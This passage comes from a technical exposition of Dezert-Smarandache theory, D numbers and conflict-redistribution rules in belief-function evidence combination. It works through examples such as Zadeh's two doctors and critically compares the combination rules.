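The memory figures come from Dezert and Smarandache's *On the generation of hyper-powersets for the DSmT*, which also explains the sequence of counts. Making one more hypothesis true can never turn an expression built from "and" and "or" from true to false. In the nineteenth century, the mathematician Richard Dedekind posed the problem of counting the true-or-false functions with this property. There are 16 true-or-false functions of two inputs, and six of them have the property. One of the six is always true and has no counterpart in the hyper-power set, which leaves five. The other counts are also one less than the number of functions with the property.

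### Free, hybrid and Shafer's models

The analyst then specifies which elements of the hyper-power set are impossible, and Dezert and Smarandache call the result a model. In the free model, nothing is impossible, so any hypotheses can be true together. In Shafer's model, every pair of hypotheses is exclusive, which reduces the hyper-power set to the ordinary subsets and makes Dempster-Shafer theory a special case. Any model in between is a hybrid model. A hybrid model can also rule out a single hypothesis, for example when a suspect turns out to have an alibi.

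Dezert and Smarandache, in *Combining uncertain and paradoxical evidences for DSm hybrid models*, work out how many distinct elements remain for three hypotheses:

| Declared impossible | Elements left |
|---|---|
| Nothing (free model) | 19 |
| "A and B and C" | 18 |
| "A and B" | 13 |
| "B and (A or C)" | 10 |
| Every pair (Shafer's model) | 8 |
| A itself | 5 |

One declaration can remove several elements because it makes some expressions equivalent. If A and B cannot both hold, "(A and B) or C" means the same as C.

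Plausibility is uninformative in the free model because it is 1 for every hypothesis, whatever the sources report. Every non-empty element includes the case in which all the hypotheses hold, so these elements are all compatible with one another. Evidence can therefore support a hypothesis in the free model but never count against it. Smarandache and Dezert accept the constant plausibility as normal.

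### The classic rule and Zadeh's doctors

For the free model, DSmT has the classic DSm rule:

m(C) = sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs of elements with A ∩ B = C

The classic rule of Dezert-Smarandache theory is the conjunctive rule applied to a longer list of propositions, which includes the overlaps between hypotheses. No overlap is treated as empty, so the conflict K is always 0, there is no conflicting mass to discard or rescale, and the rule always gives a result. The order in which the sources are combined does not affect that result.

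Dezert and Smarandache (2009), in *An introduction to DSmT*, apply the rule to Zadeh's example of two doctors, with small masses ε₁ and ε₂ for the shared diagnosis. With both set to 0.01, "tumour and concussion" gets 0.9801. This and the other masses match those from the finer frame when a report of one disease left the others open.

Dezert and Smarandache consider this result more trustworthy than Dempster's. But in their dispute with Haenni they insisted that the diseases in Zadeh's example exclude each other. If so, the free model is not allowed here under their own theory, and they need a rule that can handle exclusions.

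### The hybrid rule

The hybrid DSm rule starts from the same products. Where each product m₁(X) × m₂(Y) goes depends on what the model allows:

- If "X and Y" is possible, the product goes there, as in the classic rule. The total that an element A receives in this way is S₁(A).
- If X and Y are both impossible in themselves, the product goes to the hypotheses that make them up, joined by "or". If that is impossible too, it goes to the whole frame. This total is S₂(A).
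- If "X and Y" is impossible but "X or Y" is not, the product goes to "X or Y". This total is S₃(A).

The combined mass is m(A) = S₁(A) + S₂(A) + S₃(A) for every A that the model allows, and 0 for the rest.

Dezert and Smarandache give a case in which an analyst combines two experts' masses under the free model and only afterwards learns that the four hypotheses, A, B, C and D, exclude each other. Expert 1 puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on C, while Expert 2 puts 0.2 on B and 0.8 on D.

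| Product | Free model, classic rule | After the exclusions, hybrid rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | "A and B" | "A or B" |
| 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | "A and D" | "A or D" |
| 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | "B and C" | "B or C" |
| 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | "C and D" | "C or D" |

Dempster's rule is undefined here because every pair of reports conflicts. Under the hybrid rule, no single hypothesis has any belief, and the plausibilities of A, B, C and D are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the masses the experts originally gave them. The result implies that at least one expert is right but does not identify which.

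When the diseases in Zadeh's example of the doctors are exclusive, the hybrid rule moves the mass of 0.9801 to "tumour or concussion". The resulting masses match those in the R Project's version of the example, which also assumes that at least one doctor is right.

The hybrid rule gives up a useful property of Dempster's rule. Daniel (2006), in *A Generalization of the Classic Combination Rules to DSm Hyper-Power Sets*, points out that two sources can change places but that the grouping of three or more sources affects the result. Suppose that a scan adds a third report to Zadeh's example, with mass 1 on tumour:

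| Order of combination | Belief in a tumour | Largest mass |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors first, then the scan | 0.99 | Tumour, 0.99 |
| Doctor 1 and the scan first, then Doctor 2 | 0 | "Tumour or concussion", 0.9801 |
| All three at once | 0 | "Tumour or concussion", 0.9801 |

Dempster's rule gives no result for these reports, since Doctor 2 excludes a tumour and the scan excludes everything else. The hybrid rule always gives a result, but it ranges from near certainty of a tumour to no belief in one, depending on how the reports are combined. Daniel therefore recommends the version of the formula that combines all the sources at once. This requires the analyst to keep every original report and redo the combination whenever a new one arrives.

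### Daniel's comparison of the rules

Publications on DSmT had compared the hybrid rule with older rules, but nobody had defined the older rules on hyper-power sets. Daniel considered these comparisons not fully objective and supplied definitions for Dempster's rule; Yager's rule, which moves all conflicting mass to the whole frame; and Dubois and Prade's rule, which moves the product of the masses on two conflicting hypotheses X and Y to "X or Y".

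In the free model, all three give the same result as the classic and hybrid DSm rules, because the rules differ only in how they treat conflict and the free model has none. Anyone who allows the diseases in Zadeh's example to occur together can therefore still use Dempster's rule.

When some hypotheses exclude each other, the hybrid rule gives the same result as Dubois and Prade's rule in nearly every case. Daniel finds a difference only if a hypothesis is itself impossible under the model and both sources assign mass to impossible elements. Adding one term to Dubois and Prade's rule makes the two equivalent on every model.

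Dezert and Smarandache use that remaining case to show that their rule is distinct. Two witnesses report on three mutually exclusive suspects. Witness 1 gives suspects 1, 2 and 3 masses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and puts 0.3 on "1 or 2". Witness 2 gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and puts 0.1 on "1 or 2". Suspect 3 then produces a strong alibi.

| Rule | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | "1 or 2" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
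| Dempster | 0.600 | 0.314 | 0.086 | 1 |
| Yager | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Hybrid DSm | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1 |

Dubois and Prade's rule loses the mass of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from the case where both witnesses accuse the man with the alibi. The hybrid rule moves this mass to "1 or 2". If only one witness accuses him, the hybrid rule relies on the other witness's testimony.

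The objection to Dubois and Prade's formula is correct, but the analyst can get the same result without a new rule. Given the alibi, any testimony against suspect 3 was mistaken and is no evidence about the other two. If the analyst moves that mass to "1 or 2" before combining, the masses on suspect 1, suspect 2 and "1 or 2" are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for Witness 1, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for Witness 2. Dubois and Prade's rule then gives 0.34, 0.25 and 0.41, the same as the hybrid rule.

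### Can anyone refine "tall"?

The case for DSmT as a separate theory rests mainly on the vagueness of ordinary words. A finer frame requires exclusive elements, and Smarandache and Dezert argue that nobody can identify such elements for concepts such as tallness, cold or pleasure. "Small" has no definite boundary, and two witnesses may use different reference points. They conclude that Dempster-Shafer theory presupposes a refinement that doesn't exist for most problems stated in ordinary language.

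They test the point on two witnesses who describe a person's height:

m₁(Small) = 0.4, m₁(Tall) = 0.5, m₁(Small or Tall) = 0.1

m₂(Small) = 0.6, m₂(Tall) = 0.2, m₂(Small or Tall) = 0.2

They first apply the classic rule. Then, for the sake of argument, they invent a frame of three exclusive heights, "small only", "medium" and "tall only". Small is the union of the first two, Tall is the union of the last two, and "medium" is their overlap. Dempster's rule on this frame gives the same masses as the classic rule. The last column of the table adds the results of Dempster's rule with Small and Tall treated as exclusive.

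| | Classic DSm rule | Dempster's rule, three heights | Dempster's rule, exclusive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.613 |
| Tall | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.355 |
| "Small or Tall" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| "Small and Tall" | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |

Smarandache and Dezert take the agreement between the first two columns as evidence that refinement only adds useless complexity. But the agreement also shows that Dempster's rule can handle the example without anyone knowing where "medium" begins.

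This works in general because of a theorem that Garrett Birkhoff proved in the 1930s about finite distributive lattices. Here, such a lattice is a finite collection of propositions that is closed under "and" and "or" and obeys the usual laws. The most important law is that "X and (Y or Z)" means the same as "(X and Y) or (X and Z)". Birkhoff showed that sets can always represent the propositions, with intersection for "and" and union for "or". For Small and Tall, three points are enough, one for each height in the invented frame. The points exclude each other because they are distinct, and they need no description in centimetres. *An Interpretation of Belief Functions by means of a Probabilistic Multi-modal Logic* (2011) notes that ordinary power sets can contain hyper-power sets as substructures. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* includes a lemma that any belief function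 on a finite distributive lattice extends to the larger collection that also has "not". Cholvy's rewriting of DSmT in standard terms relies on the same correspondence between propositions and sets.

Dezert and Smarandache answer that this equivalence is only "partially true", because refinement is not always physically possible. They had already built the larger collection, which they call the super-power set, and they match its elements one to one with the subsets of a minimal finer frame. They object that the elements of that frame usually have no clear physical meaning, so nobody can assess them individually. They add that a diagram of 20 overlapping labels would be very hard to draw or read.

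The diagram would have 1,048,575 regions, but they acknowledge that a program can generate the regions easily, so no one has to draw it. Their storage scheme already represents each element of the hyper-power set as a string with one bit per region. The regions also don't have to be assessed. Witnesses who speak only of Small and Tall never put mass on "small only", and combining their reports with "and" cannot put any there.

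The two sides mean different things by refinement. The reply establishes that the calculations of DSmT never require a theory beyond Dempster and Shafer's, as long as vague propositions obey the usual laws of "and" and "or", which DSmT itself relies on. These laws also hold if "tall" is true to a degree and an analyst takes the smaller of two degrees for "and" and the larger for "or", as is common in fuzzy logic. Dezert and Smarandache are right to doubt that a witness could sensibly divide belief among "small only", "medium" and "tall only", and the reply does not show otherwise. Their doubt is a good reason to let people answer in their own words.

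Rejecting the principle of the excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, doesn't change this. The hyper-power set leaves out "not", but that alone doesn't prove the principle wrong. Belnap–Dunn logic does give up the principle, because it describes what a source has said, and a database may list two different birthdays for Tom and not record whether he likes apple pie. Even in that logic, the set of states that support a formula can represent it, while a second set contains the states that support its denial.

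Masses on a hyper-power set are mathematically sound in their own right. *Belief Functions on Distributive Lattices* extends the theory of belief functions to any distributive lattice, and *Belief functions on lattices* (2008) extends it to lattices in which the distributive law fails. Birkhoff's theorem does not apply to these lattices, so an example of vague concepts that break the distributive law would make a stronger case against refinement. Smallness and tallness, as DSmT treats them, do not break it.

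DSmT also does less to handle differing reference points than Smarandache and Dezert suggest. When both witnesses say "Small", the classic rule puts 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on Small, as if they meant the same thing. If one witness calls people small below 170 cm and the other below 180 cm, the two reports together mean "below 170 cm". In either theory, the analyst needs a separate label for each witness's use of the word to express this.

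The free model can also hide real disagreement. If the two groups of experts in Deng and Deng's hydropower example had answered High and Low, the classic rule would have put all the mass on "High and Low", and the analyst would have seen no conflict. The analyst can declare that combination impossible and keep "High and Medium", but a DSm model can only allow or exclude an overlap, so it cannot represent that High overlaps a great deal with Medium and hardly at all with Low.

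## D numbers and degrees of overlap

In D number theory, the analyst gives each pair of labels a number for how compatible they are, instead of making the yes-or-no choice of a DSm model. Yong Deng introduced D numbers in 2012, and Xinyang Deng has since written much of the theory, first with Yong Deng and later with Wen Jiang. They present it as a generalization of Dempster-Shafer theory that does not require hypotheses to exclude each other or masses to sum to 1.

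### Masses on labels that may overlap

A D number is a function D that gives a number from 0 to 1 to every subset of a finite list of labels Θ, under two constraints:

D(∅) = 0, and the sum of D(B) over all subsets B of Θ is at most 1.

The labels in a D number must be distinct but need not be mutually exclusive. The Q value is the sum of the masses, and a D number with Q = 1 is complete. A complete D number has the same form as a mass function and differs only in how the labels are interpreted.

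Deng, Hu and Deng (2014), in *Bridge Condition Assessment Using D Numbers*, describe an expert who scores a bridge from 0 to 100 using three ranges: 0 to 60, 45 to 75 and 65 to 100. The expert puts 0.5 on the first range, 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on all three together, and leaves 0.1 unassigned. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so they cannot serve as an exclusive frame unless they are split into smaller ranges that don't overlap.

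To compare real assessments, Deng and colleagues turn each D number into one score by multiplying every rating by its mass and adding the products. Bridge footings with a mass of 0.8 on rating 3 and 0.1 on rating 4 get 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.8. This score is below both ratings the inspector considered possible because the formula treats the missing 0.1 as a rating of 0. An incomplete inspection therefore makes a bridge look worse than it may be.

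### Two rules from 2014

Deng and Deng kept Dempster's rule almost unchanged and adjusted only the conflict:

D(B) = (sum of D₁(B₁) × D₂(B₂) over all pairs with B₁ ∩ B₂ = B) / (1 − K_D)

K_D = (sum of D₁(B₁) × D₂(B₂) over all pairs with B₁ ∩ B₂ = ∅) / (Q₁ × Q₂)

The reported combination of the two expert groups' answers about the hydropower station, High and Medium, puts a mass of 1 on "High ∩ Medium". But a D number gives mass only to subsets of {Low, Medium, High}, and "High ∩ Medium" is not one of them because {High} and {Medium} have no common member. The result belongs to the hyper-power set, where the classic DSm rule would also put it.

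The definition gives an analyst no way to record which labels overlap, so flu and pneumonia still conflict in Deng and Deng's flu example.

In a second 2014 paper with almost the same title, Yong Deng measures the overlap by representing each label as a fuzzy number, a curve that shows how well each score on a scale fits the word. The curve for "Fair" rises from 0 at a score of 3 to a peak of 1 at a score of 5, then falls back to 0 at 7. The curve for "Medium Good" has the same shape between 5 and 9. The overlap of two labels is the area that lies under both curves divided by the area that lies under at least one. For Fair and Medium Good this is 0.5 / 3.5, or about 0.14.

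He averages the overlaps of all pairs into one coefficient ε, then discounts each source by ε before applying Dempster's rule. The paper's abstract gives a coefficient of 1 for fully exclusive hypotheses, while the main text gives 0. The formulas match the main text, since ε is an average of overlaps and a discount of 0 leaves Dempster's rule unchanged.

Because ε is an average, it applies equally to labels that overlap and labels that don't. With ε = 0.1, the reports High and Medium combine to 0.474 on each label and 0.053 on Θ, and so do High and Low. The result also depends on labels that nobody used, because extra labels at the far end of the scale add pairs with no overlap, which lowers the average.

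Yong Deng also proposed a new decision method, which divides the mass on a pair of labels according to the fraction of each label's area that lies in the overlap. A mass of 0.8 on "Very Poor or Poor" and 0.2 on Poor becomes 0.6 for Very Poor and 0.4 for Poor. The pignistic transformation gives 0.4 and 0.6, the opposite ranking. Very Poor ranks first under the new method because its curve is narrower, so the overlap takes up a larger part of it, but a narrower curve does not make a label more likely to be true.

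### Sending part of the conflict to the union

Deng and Jiang (2017), in *Exploring the Combination Rules of D Numbers*, gave each pair of sets B and C its own non-exclusive degree, u(B, C). The degree is 1 if the sets share a label. If each set has one label and the labels differ, the analyst chooses a number from 0 to 1. For larger sets, the degree is the highest one between any label in B and any label in C.

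Their rule splits the product of two disjoint reports:

1. If B and C share labels, D₁(B) × D₂(C) goes to B ∩ C, as in Dempster's rule.
2. If they share none, the part u(B, C) × D₁(B) × D₂(C) goes to the union B ∪ C.
3. The remaining part, (1 − u(B, C)) × D₁(B) × D₂(C), counts as conflict. The rule discards it and rescales everything else to 1.

If u is 0 for all disjoint sets, this is Dempster's rule. If u is 1 for all of them, nothing counts as conflict, and the result is the same as under Dubois and Prade's rule. Deng (2020), in *Basic concepts, definitions, and methods in D number theory*, keeps the rule for two sources. His printed formula omits the condition that B and C must be disjoint in the second step, so it would count overlapping pairs twice.

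For High and Medium, the surviving product is u, and the rule divides it by 1 − (1 − u), which is also u. Every u above 0 therefore gives {High, Medium} a mass of 1, and u = 0 gives no result, as Deng and Jiang themselves point out. In the example that motivated the theory, degrees of 0.9 and one in a million lead to the same answer.

That answer is also vague. {High, Medium} means "High or Medium", which covers scores from 4 to 10, although the two reports together allow only 6 and 7. The first group's report alone implies that the score is at least 6, but this information is lost when the rule combines it with the second group's report.

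The size of u does matter in Zadeh's example of the two doctors. The table gives the combined masses when every pair of diseases has the same degree of overlap.

| u | {T, C} | {T, M} | {M, C} | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.979 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 0.490 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

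Meningitis gets 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999u), so it competes with the other diagnoses only when u is about as small as the 0.0001 on which both doctors agree. Any moderate u gives nearly the same answer, "tumour or concussion", so the analyst does not need to choose it precisely. However, overlap between the diseases is an odd justification for that answer. If the diseases can occur together, the two reports support "tumour and concussion". If they exclude each other, as Zadeh assumed, u is 0 and meningitis gets 1, as in his result. The most plausible reason for "tumour or concussion" is that one of the doctors is wrong, which u does not measure.

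### Reports that sum to less than 1

The other condition that D numbers drop is completeness. In the flu example, Deng and Deng object to moving the doctors' unassigned 0.1 and 0.2 to the whole frame, because the symptoms may come from a disease that is not on the list. Before 2003, for instance, no doctor could have named SARS. They leave the remainder unassigned, so Q is 0.9 for Doctor 1 and 0.8 for Doctor 2. Their 2014 rule then gives:

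- K_D = (0.21 + 0.10) / (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.4306
- D(F) = 0.35 / (1 − 0.4306) = 0.6147
- D(B) = 0.06 / (1 − 0.4306) = 0.1054

The masses sum to 0.72, the product of the two Q values, so the combined result still has an unknown part. Deng and Deng consider this more natural than Dempster's result. However, the total under this rule always equals the product of the Q values, so every incomplete source adds to the unknown part, even when it brings new evidence. Suppose a third doctor puts 0.5 on flu and leaves the rest unassigned. The total falls to 0.36, all of it on flu, so a report that supports only flu has lowered the support for flu from 0.61 to 0.36. If the third doctor assigns the remainder to Θ instead, Dempster's rule raises flu from 0.783 to 0.880. A doctor with no opinion has Q = 0, and the 2014 rule then divides by zero.

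Later versions handled the missing mass differently. Deng and Jiang rescaled the result to a total f(Q₁, Q₂), a function that the analyst must supply. *D numbers theory based game-theoretic framework in adversarial decision making* (2017) drops this function because it is hard to determine in practice, and instead assigns the missing mass to an unknown event X, which may or may not overlap with the listed labels. In a 2020 paper, Deng objects that nobody can justify a value for the degree of overlap between X and a label.

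He therefore defines X as everything outside the list, fully exclusive of it, and adds a number δ from 0 to 1 that measures how complete the list is. A share δ of the missing mass 1 − Q goes to Θ, and the remaining share 1 − δ goes to X. The next table applies this to the flu example, with u = 0 for all diseases.

| | F | B | {B, U} | Θ | X | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 rule | 0.615 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.280 |
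| 2020 method, δ = 1 | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 method, δ = 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.136 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 2020 method, δ = 0 | 0.814 | 0.140 | 0 | 0 | 0.047 | 0 |

With u = 0, the last three rows are what Dempster's rule gives on a frame with one extra element, X. If the doctors' remainders went to {F, B, U, X}, the combined masses would match the row for δ = 1, except that the last 0.029 would lie on {F, B, U, X}. An unlisted disease would then have belief 0 and plausibility 0.029. Deng and Deng discussed such an element in 2014 and rejected it because it adds complexity, but it adds only one element to the frame, and nobody has to estimate δ.

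### Belief and plausibility for D numbers

The first definitions kept the standard definition of belief and extended plausibility, with Pl(A) as the sum of u(B, A) × D(B) over all B. Suppose a group is certain of High, and High has a degree of overlap of 0.5 with Medium and 0 with Low. Then Bel({High}) is 1 and Pl({Low, Medium}) is 0.5, which sum to 1.5. In the standard theory, the belief in a set and the plausibility of its complement always sum to 1.

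Deng (2019), in *Belief and plausibility measures for D numbers*, repaired this by reducing belief. With Ā for the labels outside A, the new pair is:

Bel(A) = sum of D(B) × (1 − u(B, Ā)) over all B

Pl(A) = sum of D(B) × u(B, A) over all B

High now has belief 0.5 and plausibility 1, Medium has belief 0 and plausibility 0.5, and {High, Medium} has belief 1. The sums are correct, but a group that is certain of High has a belief of only 0.5 in High. The formula treats "not High" as the other labels on the list, although some scores are both High and Medium, so the 0.5 is closer to a belief in "High and nothing else". On the scale from 0 to 10, the same report gives High a belief of 1.

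The change also affects an earlier measure of how uncertain a D number is. Deng and Jiang (2018), in *A total uncertainty measure for D numbers based on belief intervals*, compare each label's belief interval with the interval from 0 to 1, which expresses complete uncertainty. The distance between the two intervals is √(Bel² + (1 − Pl)²), and the measure adds up 1 minus this distance over all labels. According to one of their theorems, a D number with all its mass on one set has an uncertainty equal to the size of the set plus its degrees of overlap with the labels outside it. This holds for sets of two or more labels but fails for a single label. For the report High, the theorem gives 1.5, but the total under the old definition of belief is 0.5, because High has the interval from 1 to 1 and contributes 0, Medium contributes 0.5 and Low contributes 0. With the new definition the total is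 1.

### Rewriting a D number as a mass function

Deng's 2020 paper states five conditions for a non-exclusive degree:

- u is 1 for sets that share a label, and from 0 to 1 for other non-empty sets.
- u(B, C) = u(C, B).
- Adding labels to a set never lowers its degree with another set.
- The degree with a union is at most the sum of the degrees with its parts.
- The degree with the empty set is 0.

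He then presents a theorem that the new Bel is always a belief function in Shafer's sense, meaning that some ordinary mass function produces it. The five conditions are not quite enough to guarantee this. Take four labels a, b, c and d, where b, c and d exclude each other. Let a, and any set that contains a, have degree 0.5 with any one or two of the remaining labels, and let a have degree 0.9 with {b, c, d}. All five conditions hold. If a report assigns all its mass to a, the formula gives belief 0.5 to {a, b}, 0.5 to {a, c} and 0.1 to {a}. A belief function would then have to give {a, b, c} at least 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, but the formula gives it 0.5.

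The theorem does hold for the construction that the papers on D numbers use in practice. The analyst supplies a degree R for each pair of labels, with R = 1 between a label and itself, and u(B, C) is the highest R between a member of B and a member of C. A complete D number can then be rewritten as a mass function in three steps:

1. Draw a threshold t at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.
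2. Enlarge each focal set B by every label whose R with some member of B is at least t.
3. Give the mass D(B) to the enlarged set. Over all thresholds, this spreads D(B) over B and some larger sets.

The ordinary belief in A is the total mass on enlarged sets contained in A. An enlarged set is contained in A exactly when no label outside A reaches the threshold t, so t must exceed u(B, Ā), the highest R between a member of B and a label in Ā. This happens with probability 1 − u(B, Ā). The ordinary belief is therefore the sum of D(B) × (1 − u(B, Ā)), which is the D number's own Bel. If B already has a member outside A, then u(B, Ā) = 1 and the probability is 0.

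The threshold expresses how loosely a speaker uses a word. With a low threshold, "High" also covers what others call "Medium". In Dempster's construction, the thresholds are possible states of the source. The translation can be reversed, recovering the original D number from the beliefs, as long as no set overlaps its complement to degree 1.

A mass function on an exclusive frame can therefore express anything that D numbers of this kind can, so any difference must come from the combination rule. Suppose High and Medium have R = 0.5, and Low overlaps with neither. A report of High becomes 0.5 on High and 0.5 on {High, Medium}, and a report of Medium becomes 0.5 on Medium and 0.5 on {High, Medium}. Combining them gives four products of 0.25 each, one of which is conflict. Dempster's rule gives one third each to High, Medium and {High, Medium}, while the D number rule puts all the mass on {High,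 Medium}.

Unlike the D number rule, this method gives results that depend on the degree of overlap. At R = 0.1, High and Medium get 0.474 each and {High, Medium} gets 0.053, and at R = 0.9 the pair gets 0.818. Yong Deng's discount with ε = 0.1 gives the same figures as R = 0.1, except that it puts the 0.053 on the whole frame, including Low. Enlarging the focal sets works like a discount that moves mass only to the set of overlapping labels.

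When every pair has the same degree of overlap, the enlargement is an ordinary discount. With a degree of 0.1 for each pair of diseases, each of Zadeh's doctors keeps 90% of the original masses and moves 10% to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives tumour and concussion 0.469 each, meningitis 0.010 and the whole frame 0.053. In that case, saying how far the diseases overlap has the same effect as saying that both doctors are unreliable 10% of the time.

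Dempster's rule assumes here that the two groups have independent thresholds. If they used words equally loosely, they would share the same threshold. Both sets would be {High, Medium} for thresholds up to 0.5 and would conflict above that. Deleting the conflict leaves a mass of 1 on {High, Medium}, which is also the D number result. The results differ for Zadeh's doctors, where a shared threshold puts 0.999 on the whole frame and the D number rule puts 0.979 on {T, C}.

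### Three or more sources

The rule for combining two D numbers gives the same result in either order, but with three sources the result can depend on which two are combined first. Suppose that two sources report High and one reports Medium. Combining the two High reports first gives High, and adding Medium then gives {High, Medium}. Combining High and Medium first gives {High, Medium}, and adding the second High report then gives High, because {High, Medium} and {High} intersect in {High}.

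Researchers have proposed several ways around this. Deng's 2020 rule combines all sources at once. When the reports have no common label, it assigns their union a share of their product proportional to the smallest degree of overlap between any two of them. The 2017 game theory paper keeps the two-source rule for evidence that arrives in sequence. For several opinions about the same event, it takes a weighted average of the D numbers and combines the average with itself. The next table uses a degree of overlap of 0.5 and gives the three groups equal weight.

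| Method | High | Medium | {High, Medium} |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, High, then Medium | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| High, Medium, then High | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three at once | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies of the average | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Dempster's rule on enlarged sets, in any order | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Combining all sources at once removes the dependence on order but makes the majority irrelevant, since a hundred reports of High and one of Medium would also give {High, Medium}. The average takes the majority into account, but it no longer combines independent evidence, because it replaces three reports with three copies of their average. An earlier rule for several D numbers had the more basic defect that its result changed with the order of the sources, according to *A Modified Combination Rule for D Numbers Theory* (2016).

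### Choosing the degrees, and the applications

Most papers calculate the degrees from fuzzy numbers, as Yong Deng did, by dividing the area of the overlap by the area of the union. This ratio does not always measure compatibility. If Good covers the scores from 7 to 10 and Very Good covers 9 to 10, the ratio is one third, although all very good work is good. The degree is also symmetric, so it cannot represent that Very Good implies Good but not the reverse. It reduces the relation between two curves to one number, although an analyst who can draw the curves already has a scale of exclusive scores.

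Deng and Jiang (2017), in *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, apply the theory to a hospital's ranking of six possible failures during general anaesthesia. Five assessors rate each failure for occurrence, severity and the chance that nobody detects it, on a scale of seven words from Very Low to Very High. Neighbouring words have a degree of overlap of 0.09 or 0.11, and all other pairs have 0. A word's mass is the share of assessors who chose it. The analysts then combine the three criteria in order of weight, starting with severity, then occurrence, then detection.

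The sixth failure ranks as the most serious. All five assessors rated its severity High. For occurrence, two chose Medium, two Medium High and one High. For detection, three chose Low, one Very Low and one Medium. The combined D number has a mass of 1 on {Medium, Medium High, High}. This result doesn't reflect the judgment of the four assessors who considered a missed detection unlikely.

Recomputing the steps explains why. Severity and occurrence combine to 0.846 on High and 0.154 on {Medium High, High}. High has an overlap of 0 with all three detection ratings, so all its products count as conflict. {Medium High, High} overlaps only with Medium, to a degree of 0.091. The only surviving product is 0.154 × 0.2 × 0.091 = 0.0028. The rule discards the other 99.7% and rescales this product to 1. D numbers were designed to soften false conflict, but here they reproduce the pattern of Zadeh's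 example. If detection had carried more weight than occurrence, the analysts would have combined it with severity first, and the rule would have given no result.

Deng and Jiang compare their ranking with that of VIKOR, an established method for decisions with several criteria, and conclude that their model is effective. Both rankings have the same three failures in the upper half and the same failure as least serious, but they differ on the most serious, which is the third failure by VIKOR's overall index. Since nobody knows the true order, agreement between the methods is weak evidence that either is right. Yong Deng's example, in which a company chooses among three candidates for an engineering job, includes no comparison with another method, and the top two candidates score 0.986 and 0.983.

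*Distance function of D numbers* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) defines a distance between D numbers, and the game theory paper uses D numbers to work out two opponents' payoffs from expert opinions. *A framework for the fusion of non-exclusive and incomplete information* (*Applied Intelligence*, 2023) collects the formal definition of u, the new belief and plausibility, the extended rule and the method for incomplete information. *A Machine Learning-Based Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach* (Anbazhagan, Deivanayagampillai and Thanagodi, 2026) applies D numbers to the joint management of water, energy and food.

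*A state assessment method for a system with non-exclusive states* (2026) uses the theory to judge the reliability of equipment from expert opinion when statistical data are scarce. The states overlap because each one covers an interval of performance, and the degrees of overlap, u, come from these intervals. The intervals are a firmer basis for u than curves drawn for vague words, but they also make u unnecessary, because their end points already define a finer frame on which Dempster's rule works unchanged.

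## Rules that place the conflicting mass elsewhere

Dempster's rule throws away the conflict K and rescales what is left. A finer frame or a degree of overlap can make K smaller, but hypotheses that really exclude each other still produce some, and the analyst has to decide what to do with it. Many researchers keep the conjunctive rule and change only that decision. One formula covers most of their rules:

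m(A) = m∩(A) + w(A) × K

The weights w(A) sum to 1 over all subsets of the frame, including the empty set. According to Smarandache and Dezert, in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*, Inagaki published the formula in 1991, and Lefèvre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe independently rediscovered it about ten years later. Dempster's rule has w(A) = m∩(A) / (1 − K). Other weights give other rules, so there are infinitely many, and each needs a justification for where it moves K.

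### Five places for the conflict

Smets leaves the conflicting mass K on the empty set, so his rule is the conjunctive rule, with m(∅) = K. He interprets this mass as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the frame. Yager interprets conflict as a sign that the combined result is unreliable and adds K to the ignorance mass, so m(Θ) = m∩(Θ) + K.

Dubois and Prade trust both sources as long as their sets overlap. When two sets are disjoint, they assume that one of the two sources is right, and move the product to the union:

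m(A) = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over pairs with B ∩ C = A, plus the sum over disjoint pairs with B ∪ C = A

They also proposed the disjunctive rule, which moves every product to the union, even when the sets overlap:

m(A) = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∪ C = A

Pichon and Denœux explain that the conjunctive rule assumes all the sources are reliable, while the disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one is. The formula with w(A) does not cover the disjunctive rule, because that rule never forms intersections.

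In *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, Smarandache and Dezert give five rules, PCR1 to PCR5, that return the conflicting mass to the sets that caused the conflict. PCR1 divides the total conflict K in proportion to the average mass that the sources gave each set. Under this rule, a source with no information can change the result. In one of their examples, the mass of hypothesis A falls from 0.512 to 0.481 when such a source joins the first two. PCR5 avoids this by redistributing each conflicting product separately. If B and C are disjoint, the product m₁(B) × m₂(C) goes back to B and C in the ratio m₁(B) to m₂(C). A source with no information puts all its mass on the whole frame, which overlaps with every set, so it creates no conflict and changes nothing.

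For Zadeh's two doctors, with tumour (T), meningitis (M) and concussion (C), the PCR5 calculation has four products:

- T against C: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. The masses are equal, so T and C get 0.49005 each.
- T against M: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The ratio is 99 to 1, so T gets 0.009801 and M gets 0.000099.
- M against C: 0.0099 again, of which C gets 0.009801 and M gets 0.000099.
- M with M: 0.0001, which stays on M.

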